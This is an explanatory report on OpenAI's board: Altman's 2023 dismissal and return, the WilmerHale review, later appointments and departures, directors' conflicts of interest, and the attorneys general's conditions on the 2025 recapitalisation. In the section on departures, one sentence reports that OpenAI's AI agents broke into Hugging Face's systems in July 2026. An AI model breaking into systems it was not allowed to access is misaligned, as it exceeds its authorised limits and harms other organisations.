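The board's public statement, quoted in The Verge's *Chaos and lies*, said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". WilmerHale later concluded that the statement accurately described the board's decision and reasons. But it was poor crisis communication, because readers could not tell what Altman had been less than candid about or how much it mattered. An internal memo then told staff that the cause was not malfeasance, which removed the most obvious explanation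 for such an abrupt dismissal without offering another. Days later, Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, by a journalist who had interviewed Altman that week, still found the board's reasons as confusing as on the first day.

The board had some reason to say little about the dismissal, because the details would have pointed to the executives who had complained. One of them was Murati, whom the board had chosen as interim chief executive.

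### Three chief executives in three days

The day after Altman's dismissal, Fortune (2023) quoted Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, who called it shocking but said OpenAI still had a "deep bench of technical leaders". The board seems to have been similarly confident. WilmerHale found that the directors expected the dismissal to ease management problems and did not anticipate that it would destabilise the company.

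Murati seemed a reasonable choice because she knew the technology and the staff and had raised concerns about Altman. By Sunday 19 November, though, she was reportedly planning to rehire Altman and Brockman and was talking to D'Angelo about it. The board looked for someone else. According to press reports, Nat Friedman, formerly chief executive of GitHub, and Alex Wang of Scale AI turned down the job, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei declined to discuss a deal that could have merged the two companies. That night the directors appointed Emmett Shear, formerly chief executive of the streaming site Twitch.

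Shear, the new chief executive, said he would investigate how Altman's removal had come about. An investigation could have helped, but staff learned from the announcement that Shear did not have a full explanation either. Dozens of employees announced their resignations when he was appointed.

The directors had no workable succession plan. Such a plan would have required at least one candidate who had heard the reasons for the dismissal, accepted the job and agreed not to reverse the decision. To find one in advance, the four directors would have had to tell someone outside their group, and Altman might have heard of it.

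### Investors, Microsoft and the employees' letter

Altman flew home to San Francisco and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile", according to a *New Yorker* article quoted in *OpenAI #16* by the blogger thezvi. Altman has said that he first meant to accept the dismissal and that others fought it. thezvi thinks the reporting suggests otherwise, because phone records showed Altman on calls for more than twelve hours a day. Both accounts could be true if Altman changed his mind during the weekend. Brockman told Farnam Street that he and others met at Altman's house the morning after the dismissal and designed a backup company called Phoenix.

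Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI, had no advance notice of the dismissal and could not find out what had happened, according to Znews. Josh Kushner, whose firm Thrive Capital was leading a purchase of OpenAI shares that valued the company at $86 billion, quickly suspended the deal and said he would complete it only if Altman returned.

The suspended deal gave employees a direct financial interest in the outcome. A hypothetical engineer who planned to sell $800,000 of shares would be able to do so if Altman came back. Otherwise, she would keep shares in a company that was losing its leaders, with no buyer at that price. She would have a financial reason to want him back even if she disliked him or had no view on whether he had misled the directors.

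On Monday 20 November, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, and it was ready to hire OpenAI staff who followed them. The same day, 745 of about 770 employees (97%) signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board resigned. Microsoft's offer made the threat credible, because an employee who left OpenAI could expect another job with the same colleagues and chief executive.

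Not everyone who signed was sure that the board was wrong. Toner has said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman, and anyone who refused to sign would soon have been one of about 25 who had not. Some signatories probably cared most about the money, while others trusted Altman or thought that a board with good reasons would have stated them.

Murati was the first to sign the employees' letter, according to 凤凰网. Sutskever also signed it and apologised publicly for his part in the dismissal. Brockman told Farnam Street that Sutskever's post changed everything, but it did not change the board's majority. With Altman and Brockman off the board, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still held three of the four remaining votes. Throughout, they had the legal authority to reject the employees' demand and stay in office, but they had hardly anyone to carry out their decisions.

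The company's lawyers also took a side. Fortune (2023) reported that Toner told the *Wall Street Journal* the company had used an "intimidation tactic" to make her restore Altman. She said this was the context of her much-criticised remark that OpenAI's collapse could be consistent with its mission. The remark is defensible from a charity's director, who has a legal duty to serve its mission, but employees were unlikely to support a board that was willing to let their employer fail.

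### The settlement

On the evening of 21 November the parties announced an agreement for Altman to return as chief executive. McCauley, Toner and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor and Summers joined, with Taylor as chair. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct.

Altman gave up less than this suggests. Znews reports that he chose Taylor and Summers after private conversations with them, so he had a large say in who would oversee him. But he had also demanded that every director who voted against him resign, and D'Angelo did not. The directors needed Altman's staff, but they could win some concessions because nobody could force them out and he needed their signatures just as much.

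On a tense call, the board pressed Altman to acknowledge a pattern of deception, according to a *New Yorker* passage quoted by thezvi. He did not admit to one and replied, "I can't change my personality." Altman does not recall saying this. In an interview two weeks after his return, he said he was still somewhat in shock and called the lessons he had learned important despite their "painful cost" (Mollman, 2023).

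### The WilmerHale review

A special committee of the new board hired WilmerHale on 8 December. The firm examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and their advisers. It reported in March 2024 that the previous board's trust in Altman had broken down but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board then endorsed his return and gave him back his board seat.

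Altman's supporters can fairly cite WilmerHale's review as finding, on far more documents than the old board had seen, that nothing obliged the directors to dismiss him. But a board may dismiss a chief executive because it no longer trusts what he tells it, and WilmerHale accepted that the old board had done so and had acted within its rights. The review did not publicly decide whether Altman had deceived the directors, which was the main question in dispute.

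OpenAI released only a summary of the review. According to Znews, there was no written report. People close to the review told the *New Yorker* that the lawyers looked mainly for clear evidence of crimes, and one said the review had not concluded that Altman was a man of perfect integrity. Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* in 2024 that OpenAI had not explained how the reviewers reached their conclusion or shared the report inside or outside the company, according to The Decoder.

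The committee that received the findings also had a problem with independence. It reported to a board of three, two of whom Altman had reportedly helped to choose. The third, D'Angelo, had voted to dismiss him, so he had a stake in the opposite result. This does not show that the committee reached the wrong answer, but a published report would have let others check it, including former employees. OpenAI's exit contracts barred some of them from criticising the company at the time. Altman said he had not known about those clauses, and OpenAI began to remove them.

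### Inexperience or leverage

One explanation for the board's failure is that inexperienced directors mishandled a defensible decision. If so, one would expect the directors to have made mistakes that an experienced board would have avoided, most of the opposition to have come after those mistakes, and the people who knew the directors' reasons best to have been the most likely to stand by them. The other explanation is that no board could have prevailed against both employees with valuable shares and a partner able to hire them all. In that case, one would expect people to have sided with Altman whatever they knew about the evidence, and the pressure to have come from those with the most money or jobs at stake.

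The evidence that the board made mistakes is strong. WilmerHale's findings on haste, notice and inquiry indicate that it had not prepared, as does its search for a new chief executive after Altman had gone. On Saturday, before the employees' letter and Microsoft's offer, the directors had reportedly agreed in principle to resign and let Altman return, although the deadline passed without a deal. If they had decided beforehand how much disruption they would accept, they should not have wavered within a day. Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026) reports that Toner, asked in a November 2026 interview with The Verge's podcast Decoder whether she would do it again, answered "of course" and said the directors had known it would be painful. This is hard to reconcile fully with WilmerHale's finding that they did not expect to destabilise the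 company, though they may have expected an unpleasant week rather than a mass resignation.

The board had business experience, since D'Angelo ran a technology company, and it had outside advisers, whom WilmerHale interviewed. But as far as their public biographies show, none of the directors had removed the chief executive of a company this large. Hoffman, whose experience with founders and investors was the nearest substitute, had left earlier that year. There were also only four directors, one of whom changed sides on Monday, and they had to negotiate with Altman, recruit a successor, answer the press and reassure 770 employees with no staff of their own.

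The best evidence for the leverage explanation is that Murati and Sutskever signed the letter. Both had complained about Altman, and Sutskever had compiled the case against him, so the vagueness of the public statement can't be why they signed. If the two people inside the company who knew most about the board's reasons still wanted Altman back, it is hard to believe that a clearer statement would have stopped many of the other 743 from signing. Kushner's condition and Microsoft's offer also fit this explanation, since neither depended on anyone deciding whether Altman had been honest.

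The dispute on Friday was over whether Altman should run OpenAI, but by Monday, 20 November, the company's survival was in doubt. An employee could have supported the dismissal and still signed the letter to save the company. According to the inexperience explanation, the board's own mistakes had created that emergency. The signatures therefore show that the staff had overwhelming leverage that Monday, but not that they would have had it against a board that had prepared.

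A prepared board would have had a successor who had agreed to serve and a detailed account of its reasons ready for staff, and it would have spoken to Nadella beforehand. The successor would probably have helped most, because the vacancy gave everyone a reason to treat the dismissal as reversible. Nadella might have accepted a planned handover that protected Microsoft's investment, or he might have told Altman immediately.

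The claim that no board could have won is therefore too strong, but inexperience alone does not explain why the directors prepared so little. They kept their plan secret because they thought Altman had enough leverage to defeat it if he found out. Every step that would have strengthened their position after the dismissal required telling more people beforehand. A board in that position needs directors whom staff and investors already trust, so that it can ask for support at short notice. By November 2023, OpenAI's outside directors had few such relationships.

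## OpenAI's rebuilt board and its later departures, 2023 to 2026

The November 2023 settlement left OpenAI with three directors: Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo. By January 2025 the board had ten members. Two directors left during 2025, and the board stayed at eight until July 2026. Since September 2026 it has had eleven.

### A board of three

Taylor had been co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce and chair of Twitter. Summers was an economist and former US Treasury secretary. A week after the settlement, *3 problems with the new OpenAI board* (MacLellan, 2023) reported the views of two advisers on board recruitment. Greg Lau of RSR Partners expected Taylor and Summers to bring order, but he wanted directors who understood AI and the debate about where it was going. Patricia Lenkov of Agility Executive Search thought the board had too little legal, cybersecurity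 and governance experience, and too few people from other parts of the world.

Lenkov also thought three directors were too few to challenge one another. With the usual majority quorum, any two of them could have held a meeting and committed OpenAI to a decision. All three were white men, because the settlement had removed the board's two women.

Lenkov also told the board to prepare for Altman's possible departure with "not only a Plan B but a Plan C as well". The failed search for a successor that month had shown this to be sensible. She also wanted the directors to declare "their unequivocal support for Sam Altman", because instability at the top distracts employees. That advice is harder to accept, because the board had not yet hired WilmerHale to investigate Altman, and directors who had promised such support would have found it awkward to act on a critical report.

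### Microsoft's observer seat

MacLellan mentioned a press report that the board might eventually include a seat for Microsoft. On 29 November 2023 OpenAI announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer instead. Nadella had received no warning of Altman's dismissal. An observer would normally learn of such a decision in advance, but might not have in this case, since the four directors who dismissed Altman had kept their plan from two other directors.

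Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, saying it no longer needed the role because the new board had made enough progress. Competition authorities in the United States, the European Union and Britain were examining its relationship with OpenAI at the time. This probably influenced the decision, because an observer seat gives an investor inside knowledge of a company it also competes with. OpenAI said it would keep its main partners and investors informed through regular meetings.

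According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI Group when the October 2025 recapitalisation closed, slightly more than the OpenAI Foundation's 26%. But the Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors and can replace them at any time, so Microsoft's larger stake does not entitle it to a board seat.

### The appointments

| Director | Joined | Field | Other roles |
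|---|---|---|---|
| Adam D'Angelo | April 2018 | Technology companies | Chief executive of Quora |
| Bret Taylor (chair) | November 2023 | Business software | Co-founder of Sierra, an AI company |
| Larry Summers | November 2023; left November 2025 | Economics and government | Harvard professor |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | March 2024 | Medicine and philanthropy; former head of the Gates Foundation | Pfizer's board (in 2024) |
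| Nicole Seligman | March 2024 | Law; former general counsel of Sony | Boards of Paramount Global, MeiraGTx and Intuitive Machines (in 2024) |
| Fidji Simo | March 2024; left in 2025 | Consumer technology | Chief executive of Instacart; Shopify's board |
| Sam Altman | Returned March 2024 | OpenAI's chief executive | Insider director |
| Paul Nakasone | June 2024 | Cybersecurity and intelligence; retired general, former head of the National Security Agency | None listed |
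| Zico Kolter | August 2024 | AI safety and robustness research | Professor at Carnegie Mellon University |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | January 2025 | Infrastructure investment | Chief executive of Global Infrastructure Partners; senior managing director at BlackRock |
| David Vélez | July 2026 | Banking and venture capital | Founder and chief executive of Nubank |
| Robin Vince | July 2026 | Banking and risk management | Chief executive of BNY |

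The board filled most of the gaps that Lau and Lenkov had identified. Seligman brought legal experience within four months of the settlement, Nakasone brought cybersecurity within seven, and Kolter brought knowledge of AI within nine. International experience took more than two and a half years, until Vélez, a Colombian who built his bank in Brazil, joined. The board did less about the shortage of women, who held three of nine seats in January 2023 and two of eleven in December 2026.

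When OpenAI announced the March 2024 board appointments, it also said it had adopted new governance guidelines, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and created more committees, including one on mission and strategy. It also set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, which gives worried staff a more formal channel than Sutskever's secret memos. They will use it only if they trust the people who answer it.

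Everyone in the table except Summers and Simo still serves. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, became the eleventh member in September 2026. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment written a year after the recapitalisation, also counts eleven members. OpenAI had announced no further change by early December.

### Skills gained and lost

The board of January 2023, before Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd left, is a fairer baseline than the depleted board of November 2023. Some directors appear in more than one row.

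| Experience | January 2023, nine directors | December 2026, eleven directors |
|---|---|---|
| Founding or running technology companies | Altman, Brockman, D'Angelo, Hoffman, McCauley, Zilis | Altman, D'Angelo, Taylor, Vélez |
| Heading a large organisation other than OpenAI | None at the time | Desmond-Hellmann, Ogunlesi, Taylor, Vélez, Vince |
| Finance and investment | Hoffman | Ogunlesi, Vélez, Vince |
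| Law | None | Seligman; Ogunlesi, who practised before moving into banking |
| Government and national security | Hurd | Nakasone, Christiano |
| AI policy | Hurd, Toner; McCauley through an advisory board | Christiano |
| AI research, including safety | Sutskever | Kolter, Christiano |

The board gained most in experience of finance and managing big institutions. Vince spent 26 years at Goldman Sachs, where the OpenAI Foundation says he served as chief risk officer, treasurer and head of operations. The Information has reported that OpenAI raised its forecast of cash burn through 2030 by $111 billion, and a director who has managed a bank's funding is better placed than most to question such a forecast.

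Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, interprets the two appointments as preparation for selling shares to the public, possibly in 2027. A listed company needs directors who can oversee its accounts, and well-known bankers reassure investors. The Foundation gave broader reasons. Taylor said their experience would help as OpenAI served more businesses and people, and the announcement also mentioned their philanthropy. Vélez and his wife, for example, fund work on education and democratic governance in Latin America. These reasons are compatible, but their order of priority matters because bankers who join mainly to prepare a share sale will spend much of their time on what investors want to know.

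The board lost most of its expertise in AI policy. Hurd and Toner had both worked on the subject, and in OpenAI's *Will Hurd joins*, Brockman called Hurd one of the leading experts in it. McCauley advised a research centre on AI governance. None of the three remained after the settlement, and the board also lost Sutskever, its only leading AI researcher. It then had no specialist in AI safety or AI policy for almost nine months, during which it reviewed Altman's dismissal and rewrote its governance rules.

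Kolter's appointment in August 2024 restored some of the expertise the board had lost. OpenAI (2024) presented it as adding expertise in AI safety and alignment. His research includes automated methods for testing how robust AI models are, so he can judge whether a safety test measures what the company claims. Sutskever could presumably do that too, but he was an executive assessing his own company's work, while Kolter is an outsider. Toner's field was AI policy, and the board had no one with closely similar expertise until it added Christiano, who has worked on AI standards in the US government.

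Both specialists sit only on the Foundation's board and have no vote on OpenAI Group's board. None of the Group's nine voting directors has AI safety or AI policy as their main field.

The old board's outside directors lacked the standing with investors and employees that might have made their decision to dismiss Altman hold. The new board, which includes Taylor, Ogunlesi and Vince, has much more standing, and investors would probably listen if it dismissed a chief executive. But these directors have more to lose from a public fight with the technology industry, and they may be less likely than Toner and McCauley to start one. The new board and Altman have not yet had an open dispute that would test either possibility.

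The appointments also reduced the time available to the board. Half of the ten outside directors (Taylor, D'Angelo, Ogunlesi, Vélez and Vince) run other companies. A chief executive of a large bank may find it hard to give much more than the three hours a week that outside directors gave in 2022, and the work has grown because most directors now serve on two boards.

### Simo and Summers leave

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that Simo would become its chief executive of applications, in charge of its products and reporting to Altman. She started that August. OpenAI's *Our structure*, which describes the board after the recapitalisation, does not list her as a director. Her departure reduced the board from ten directors to nine.

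Simo's departure left the board more independent than it would have been had she stayed, because she would have become a second insider, helping to oversee her own boss. Her independence before the announcement is harder to judge, because a director who is discussing a job with the chief executive has a reason to stay on good terms with him, and the board was responsible for his pay and performance. Simo may have stepped back from such decisions as soon as the discussions began, but outsiders do not know when they began or what she did.

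The board lost few skills when Simo left it, since Taylor and D'Angelo also knew how to run technology companies. OpenAI briefly gained an executive who understood the board. *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI's number two job* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that she left the company's second most senior post in July 2026 and became a part-time adviser, after a chronic illness worsened during medical leave. As a former director who already ran much of the business, she would have been an obvious temporary successor if Altman had left suddenly. Her departure therefore makes Lenkov's advice about a Plan C look better in hindsight. Simo also could not quickly return as an independent director under the NYSE's three-year rule for former employees.

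Summers resigned on 19 November 2025. A week earlier, a congressional committee had released his correspondence with Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender, and Summers then said he would step back from public commitments. His resignation had no known connection to a dispute at OpenAI. It left the board with eight members and no economist.

| Departure | Reason | Directors before and after | Outsiders and insiders afterwards | Next appointment |
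|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd, February to May 2023 | Possible conflicts; none given; election campaign | 9 to 6 | 3 and 3 | None before Altman's dismissal in November |
| Simo, 2025 | Became an executive | 10 to 9 | 8 and 1 | July 2026, more than eight months later |
| Summers, November 2025 | Fallout from the Epstein correspondence | 9 to 8 | 7 and 1 | July 2026, eight months later |

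OpenAI did not name replacements for Simo or Summers. If Vélez and Vince took their places, the board replaced people no faster than it had in 2023, but the delay weakened the outsiders' voting position much less. In 2023 three departures reduced the outsiders from a comfortable majority to a tie with the insiders. After Simo and Summers left, the board had seven outsiders and one insider, Altman. A majority of eight is five, so the outsiders could still have dismissed him if two of them had disagreed or been absent.

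This is mostly because the rebuilt board had only one insider. If Brockman and another executive had also held seats, Summers's resignation would have left seven outsiders and three insiders. The outsiders would still have had a majority, but the chief executive would have had two other insiders to work with when the outsiders disagreed. Having only one insider also makes a deadlock over nominations, like the one reported in 2023, less likely. Altman could not have blocked Vélez or Vince without persuading several outsiders to join him.

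The number of directors is a weaker measure of the board's expertise. Nakasone is its only cybersecurity specialist, so a single resignation could leave the board without that expertise even if a large majority of directors were still outsiders. The board lost its economist through a resignation in 2025, and its only former congressman when Hurd left in 2023. Vélez and Vince know banking and markets, but neither directly replaces a former US Treasury secretary, especially on how AI might affect employment.

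No visible lapse in oversight followed either departure, but this is weak evidence that oversight held up, because OpenAI does not publish the minutes, attendance or votes that might reveal a lapse. OpenAI says the directors approved the terms of the recapitalisation unanimously, after Simo had become an executive, but a unanimous vote does not show how much they debated the terms. The board still had eight members in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outsiders cannot tell whether an extra director would have asked a useful question about the agents beforehand. In 2023 the public learned how far relations between the board and Altman had broken down only because the board dismissed him.

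### Customers, competitors and business partners

Vélez and Vince both run companies that are customers of OpenAI. Nubank has used its models in customer service, and BNY has used them in its AI platform for staff. The OpenAI Foundation did not mention these relationships when it announced the appointments.

A customer's chief executive wants low prices, reliable service and early access to better models. Low prices conflict with OpenAI's financial interests, but one vote on prices would make little difference to a bank the size of BNY. Access to models matters more to OpenAI's mission. If the directors considered withdrawing a model for safety reasons, Vélez and Vince would know that their own companies might have to rebuild products that relied on it. They would also know what a faulty model can do inside a regulated bank, which might make them more cautious than a director who had never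 used one at that scale.

Under the 2% limit in the NYSE's independence test, which does not yet bind OpenAI, a bank with revenue of $15 billion could pay OpenAI $300 million a year without automatically disqualifying a director who works at the bank. The board would still have to decide whether the relationship was material, but the directors would be judging their own colleague.

Other directors have ties that raise similar questions. Taylor's company, Sierra, sells customer-service AI agents. It needs the kind of models that OpenAI supplies, and it could lose business if OpenAI sold a competing product. D'Angelo has been in a similar position since Quora built Poe, its chatbot platform. Ogunlesi's firm invests in infrastructure, including data centres, and OpenAI needs enormous computing capacity. Simo was Instacart's chief executive when she joined the board, and Instacart had already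 built features on OpenAI's models.

Seligman's seat at Paramount Global in 2024 was a more distant connection. Film companies and AI developers disagree about whether developers may train models on copyrighted work, so a director of both could face a conflict if OpenAI negotiated with a studio. Desmond-Hellmann's seat at Pfizer would matter mainly if OpenAI and Pfizer did substantial business together. Neither woman ran the other company, and a board seat usually creates a weaker interest than leading or owning a business.

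In June 2026 OpenAI described seven of its eight directors, all except Altman, as independent. The seven included Taylor, D'Angelo and Ogunlesi, so OpenAI evidently does not think their outside businesses disqualify them. The Foundation's July announcement did not describe Vélez and Vince as "independent", though they are independent in the narrower sense that they do not work for OpenAI.

OpenAI's position is easier to defend for Vélez and Vince than for Taylor and D'Angelo. A bank that buys AI services can usually switch suppliers, while a company that sells AI products may gain directly from knowing what OpenAI plans to release. Taylor's role is more sensitive than D'Angelo's because the chair normally shapes the agenda and decides how much time each subject gets, an influence he keeps even if he leaves the room for a vote.

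The strengthened conflict-of-interest policy of March 2024 may address these problems, but OpenAI did not explain in its announcement what had changed. To judge how well the policy works, outsiders would need to know which discussions Taylor and D'Angelo recuse themselves from, and who leads the board when Taylor does so.

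## The attorneys general's conditions on OpenAI's two boards, 2025 to 2026

Nine of OpenAI's eleven directors serve on the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions on both boards when they allowed the October 2025 recapitalisation.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation run the business while the nonprofit paid for charitable work. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI changed this plan after pressure from Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, and Rob Bonta, California's. The Foundation can appoint and remove OpenAI Group's directors because it holds a special class of shares, Class N. Castanet's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* quotes Bret Taylor,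 who chairs both boards, as writing that the nonprofit "remains in control of the for-profit".

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and campaigners who had opposed the restructuring, explains that shareholders, as well as the Foundation, can remove a Group director. Shareholders need a two-thirds vote and can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, the other shareholders need about 90% of the remaining shares (66.7 ÷ 74). They would need the support of Microsoft, which held about 27%. The Foundation would still choose the replacement.

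### Directors supervising themselves

When the recapitalisation closed, the Foundation had nine directors, and eight of them made up OpenAI Group's entire board. The ninth, Zico Kolter, chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can require safety measures or halt a model's release.

If Group's board had approved a profitable product that harmed the mission, Kolter could have asked the Foundation's board to remove the directors responsible. With all nine directors present, he would have needed five votes, including at least four from people whose decision he was challenging. Even honest directors would have been inclined to think their original decision was right.

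Not For Private Gain argues that the Foundation's power to hire and fire the shared directors is "effectively meaningless" as nonprofit control if those directors are loyal mainly to the company. That power would still protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The group cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI considered giving the nonprofit such powers in February 2025, when Elon Musk was attempting a takeover.

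Shared directors give the Foundation first-hand knowledge of the business, while a completely separate board would depend on OpenAI Group to tell it what was happening. But the Foundation could get that knowledge from two or three shared directors, or from observers, and doesn't need nine.

### The terms

California's terms are in a memorandum of understanding that the California Attorney General (2025) made with the nonprofit. Delaware's are in a Statement of No Objection, which has a matching paragraph for each of the clauses below.

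| California clause | Requirement | Public evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Foundation directors must further the mission and act with loyalty and care | Hard to observe from outside |
| 8 | Group directors may consider only the mission on safety and security | In Group's charter; critics doubt that OpenAI follows it |
| 10 | The SSC's chair sits only on the Foundation's board and may observe all Group board meetings | Kolter remains chair |
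| 14 | A further nonprofit-only director within a year | Paul Christiano, appointed 9 September 2026 |
| 15 | A majority of Group's directors are independent, as judged by Group's board | OpenAI considers its outside directors independent; critics dispute several |
| 16 | Only independent directors sit on Group's audit, pay and nominating committees | Press report of an audit chair; full membership undisclosed |
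| 17 | A public report at least once a year on progress towards the mission | None found |
| 21 | Annual training for directors who sit on both boards | No public confirmation |

### Duties to the mission

Clause 5 largely settles whether the Foundation's directors have a separate duty of obedience, because it lists furthering the mission alongside the duties of loyalty and care.

The same people have a different duty as directors of OpenAI Group, which is a PBC. A PBC's directors normally balance the mission against shareholders' interests, but clause 8 says that on safety and security they must consider only the mission. For example, if delaying a model by two months for more safety tests would cost $500 million in sales, Group's directors could not count that loss when deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. Nor could they count the Foundation's share of the loss, since the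 Foundation is also a shareholder.

Directors may still weigh profit in decisions that don't concern "safety and security", but OpenAI has not published a definition of that phrase. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not expressly covering lobbying, where a company might profit by opposing a safety law. It is also unclear how the rule applies to budgets. If directors divide scarce computing power between safety research and a new product, they could call it a safety decision and ignore revenue, or call it an ordinary business decision and consider it.

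The exception also depends on how directors understand the mission. The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped "safely" from the mission statement on its 2024 tax return. Clause 3 ties the directors to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so the return can't change their duty by itself. But the certificate's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity, and a director could sincerely believe that releasing a model quickly serves that goal. So although Clause 8 rules out profit as a reason for taking a risk, it doesn't require directors to be cautious.

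To help the shared directors keep their two sets of duties apart, clause 21 requires OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers to train them every year. Training may help a director notice that she is about to vote in the wrong capacity, but she still holds both roles. It is also odd that an officer of the company the directors supervise teaches them about their duties to the charity.

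### Christiano's appointment

In early September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had still not named a second nonprofit-only director, ten months after the recapitalisation. The two directors it had added in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, sat on both boards. On 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Christiano to its board and to the SSC. He also became a non-voting observer on OpenAI Group's board.

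Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he is a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models. In that role, he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. He left OpenAI long enough ago to satisfy the NYSE's three-year rule.

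Christiano's appointment clearly meets Delaware's condition, as its Department of Justice describes it, that at least two Foundation directors, including the SSC's chair, not serve on Group's board. California's wording is less clear. It requires "at least one current NFP director", besides the chair, to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano counts if "current" means in office at the deadline, but not if it means in office when the parties made the agreement, in which case an existing director had to give up a seat on Group's board.

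Clauses 3 and 9 of the memorandum give some support to the strict reading, since they use "currently" and "current" for the position before or at the recapitalisation. The purpose of the condition favours the looser reading. A nonprofit-only director is useful, whenever he joined, because he has no vote at OpenAI Group. A newcomer also has the advantage of not having made the earlier decisions he may need to review. The strict reading would also have changed the numbers very little. If one of the ten directors in August had left Group's board, two of ten would have been nonprofit-only, compared with two of eleven now.

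Christiano's observer seat is probably compatible with both agreements. Clause 10 gives Kolter full rights to observe Group's meetings but bars him from its board, so the parties evidently treated observing a board as different from serving on it. OpenAI's critics have not pressed either point. The *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement, "but just barely", and suggests it was a public relations move during an uproar over safety. The timing makes that plausible, but Not For Private Gain had asked in November 2025 for a new director with expertise relevant to overseeing safety, and Christiano fits that description well.

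His vote changes the balance on the Foundation's board only slightly. The table shows how many shared directors the nonprofit-only directors must persuade to win if everyone votes.

| Period | Foundation directors | Nonprofit-only | Majority | Shared directors needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late October 2025 | 9 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| After Summers resigned in November 2025 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| After Vélez and Vince joined in July 2026 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
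| After Christiano joined in September 2026 | 11 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

Vélez and Vince made it harder for Kolter to win a vote against the shared directors, and Christiano's arrival only reversed that effect. Christiano matters more because he could immediately take over as the SSC's chair if Kolter left. The chair may not sit on OpenAI Group's board, so nobody else on the Foundation's board could have taken over immediately if Kolter had resigned in August. However, neither state's published wording for this condition gives OpenAI a deadline for replacing a nonprofit-only director who leaves.

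### The agreed independence test

Clause 15 defines an independent director as someone who is not an employee or manager and who, "in the determination of the PBC Board", has no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement. This is stricter in principle than the IRS and NYSE tests because it covers any kind of tie and sets no minimum sum of money. In practice, its strictness depends on Group's directors, who judge one another's independence. The clause applies only to OpenAI Group's board, and the memorandum sets no independence requirement for the Foundation's board as a whole.

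In October 2025, the journalist Garrison Lovely used his newsletter, Obsolete, to question the independence of Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi because of their outside businesses. Altman is not independent because he is an employee. If Group's board had agreed with Lovely, it would have had no independent majority.

| Period | Group directors | Needed for a majority | Outsiders | Outsiders without a disputed business tie |
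|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late October 2025 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| After Summers resigned | 7 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Since July 2026 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 5, or 3 if Vélez and Vince are also disputed |

Whether OpenAI complies now therefore depends on whether Vélez and Vince count as independent even though their companies are its customers. Besides his tie through Quora, D'Angelo personally held equity in the chipmaker Cerebras, as did Altman and Brockman, according to evidence from Musk v. Altman cited in the *OpenAI Report Card*. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after the memorandum. How much D'Angelo stood to gain from the contract, and whether he stayed out of the decision, would matter a great deal to an outsider judging his independence.

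Clause 16 relies on the same definition. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that Group's three committees existed. However, Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, had said in July that Vince would chair the audit committee. If his bank's dealings with OpenAI meant he was not independent, he could not sit on it. A board that judged independence very strictly would have only Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman left to fill all three committees.

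### The first annual report

Under clause 17, OpenAI Group must publish reports "at least annually" that show its progress towards the mission. The memorandum sets no exact date for the first report, but Not For Private Gain expected it around late October 2026, a year after the recapitalisation. News coverage since then does not appear to mention one, though OpenAI could have published it without attracting attention.

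The report matters because much of the evidence on compliance is private. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to name in it the directors it considers independent, explain the standard it applies, and say how shared directors handle conflicts between their duties. Clause 17 does not require any of this, so OpenAI could publish a long account of grants and medical research without showing whether the Foundation supervises the company.

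### A real safeguard or a weak one

The conditions look strongest when compared with OpenAI's December 2024 proposal, which would have left the nonprofit with no special control over the company. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the opposition, told Lovely that the mission-only rule and the SSC's power to halt releases were "silver linings". The SSC has since delayed models at least twice. Todor Markov, another former employee, thought the Foundation directors' duty to the mission partly made up for the overlap between the boards, because it gave the attorneys general a continuing means of enforcement.

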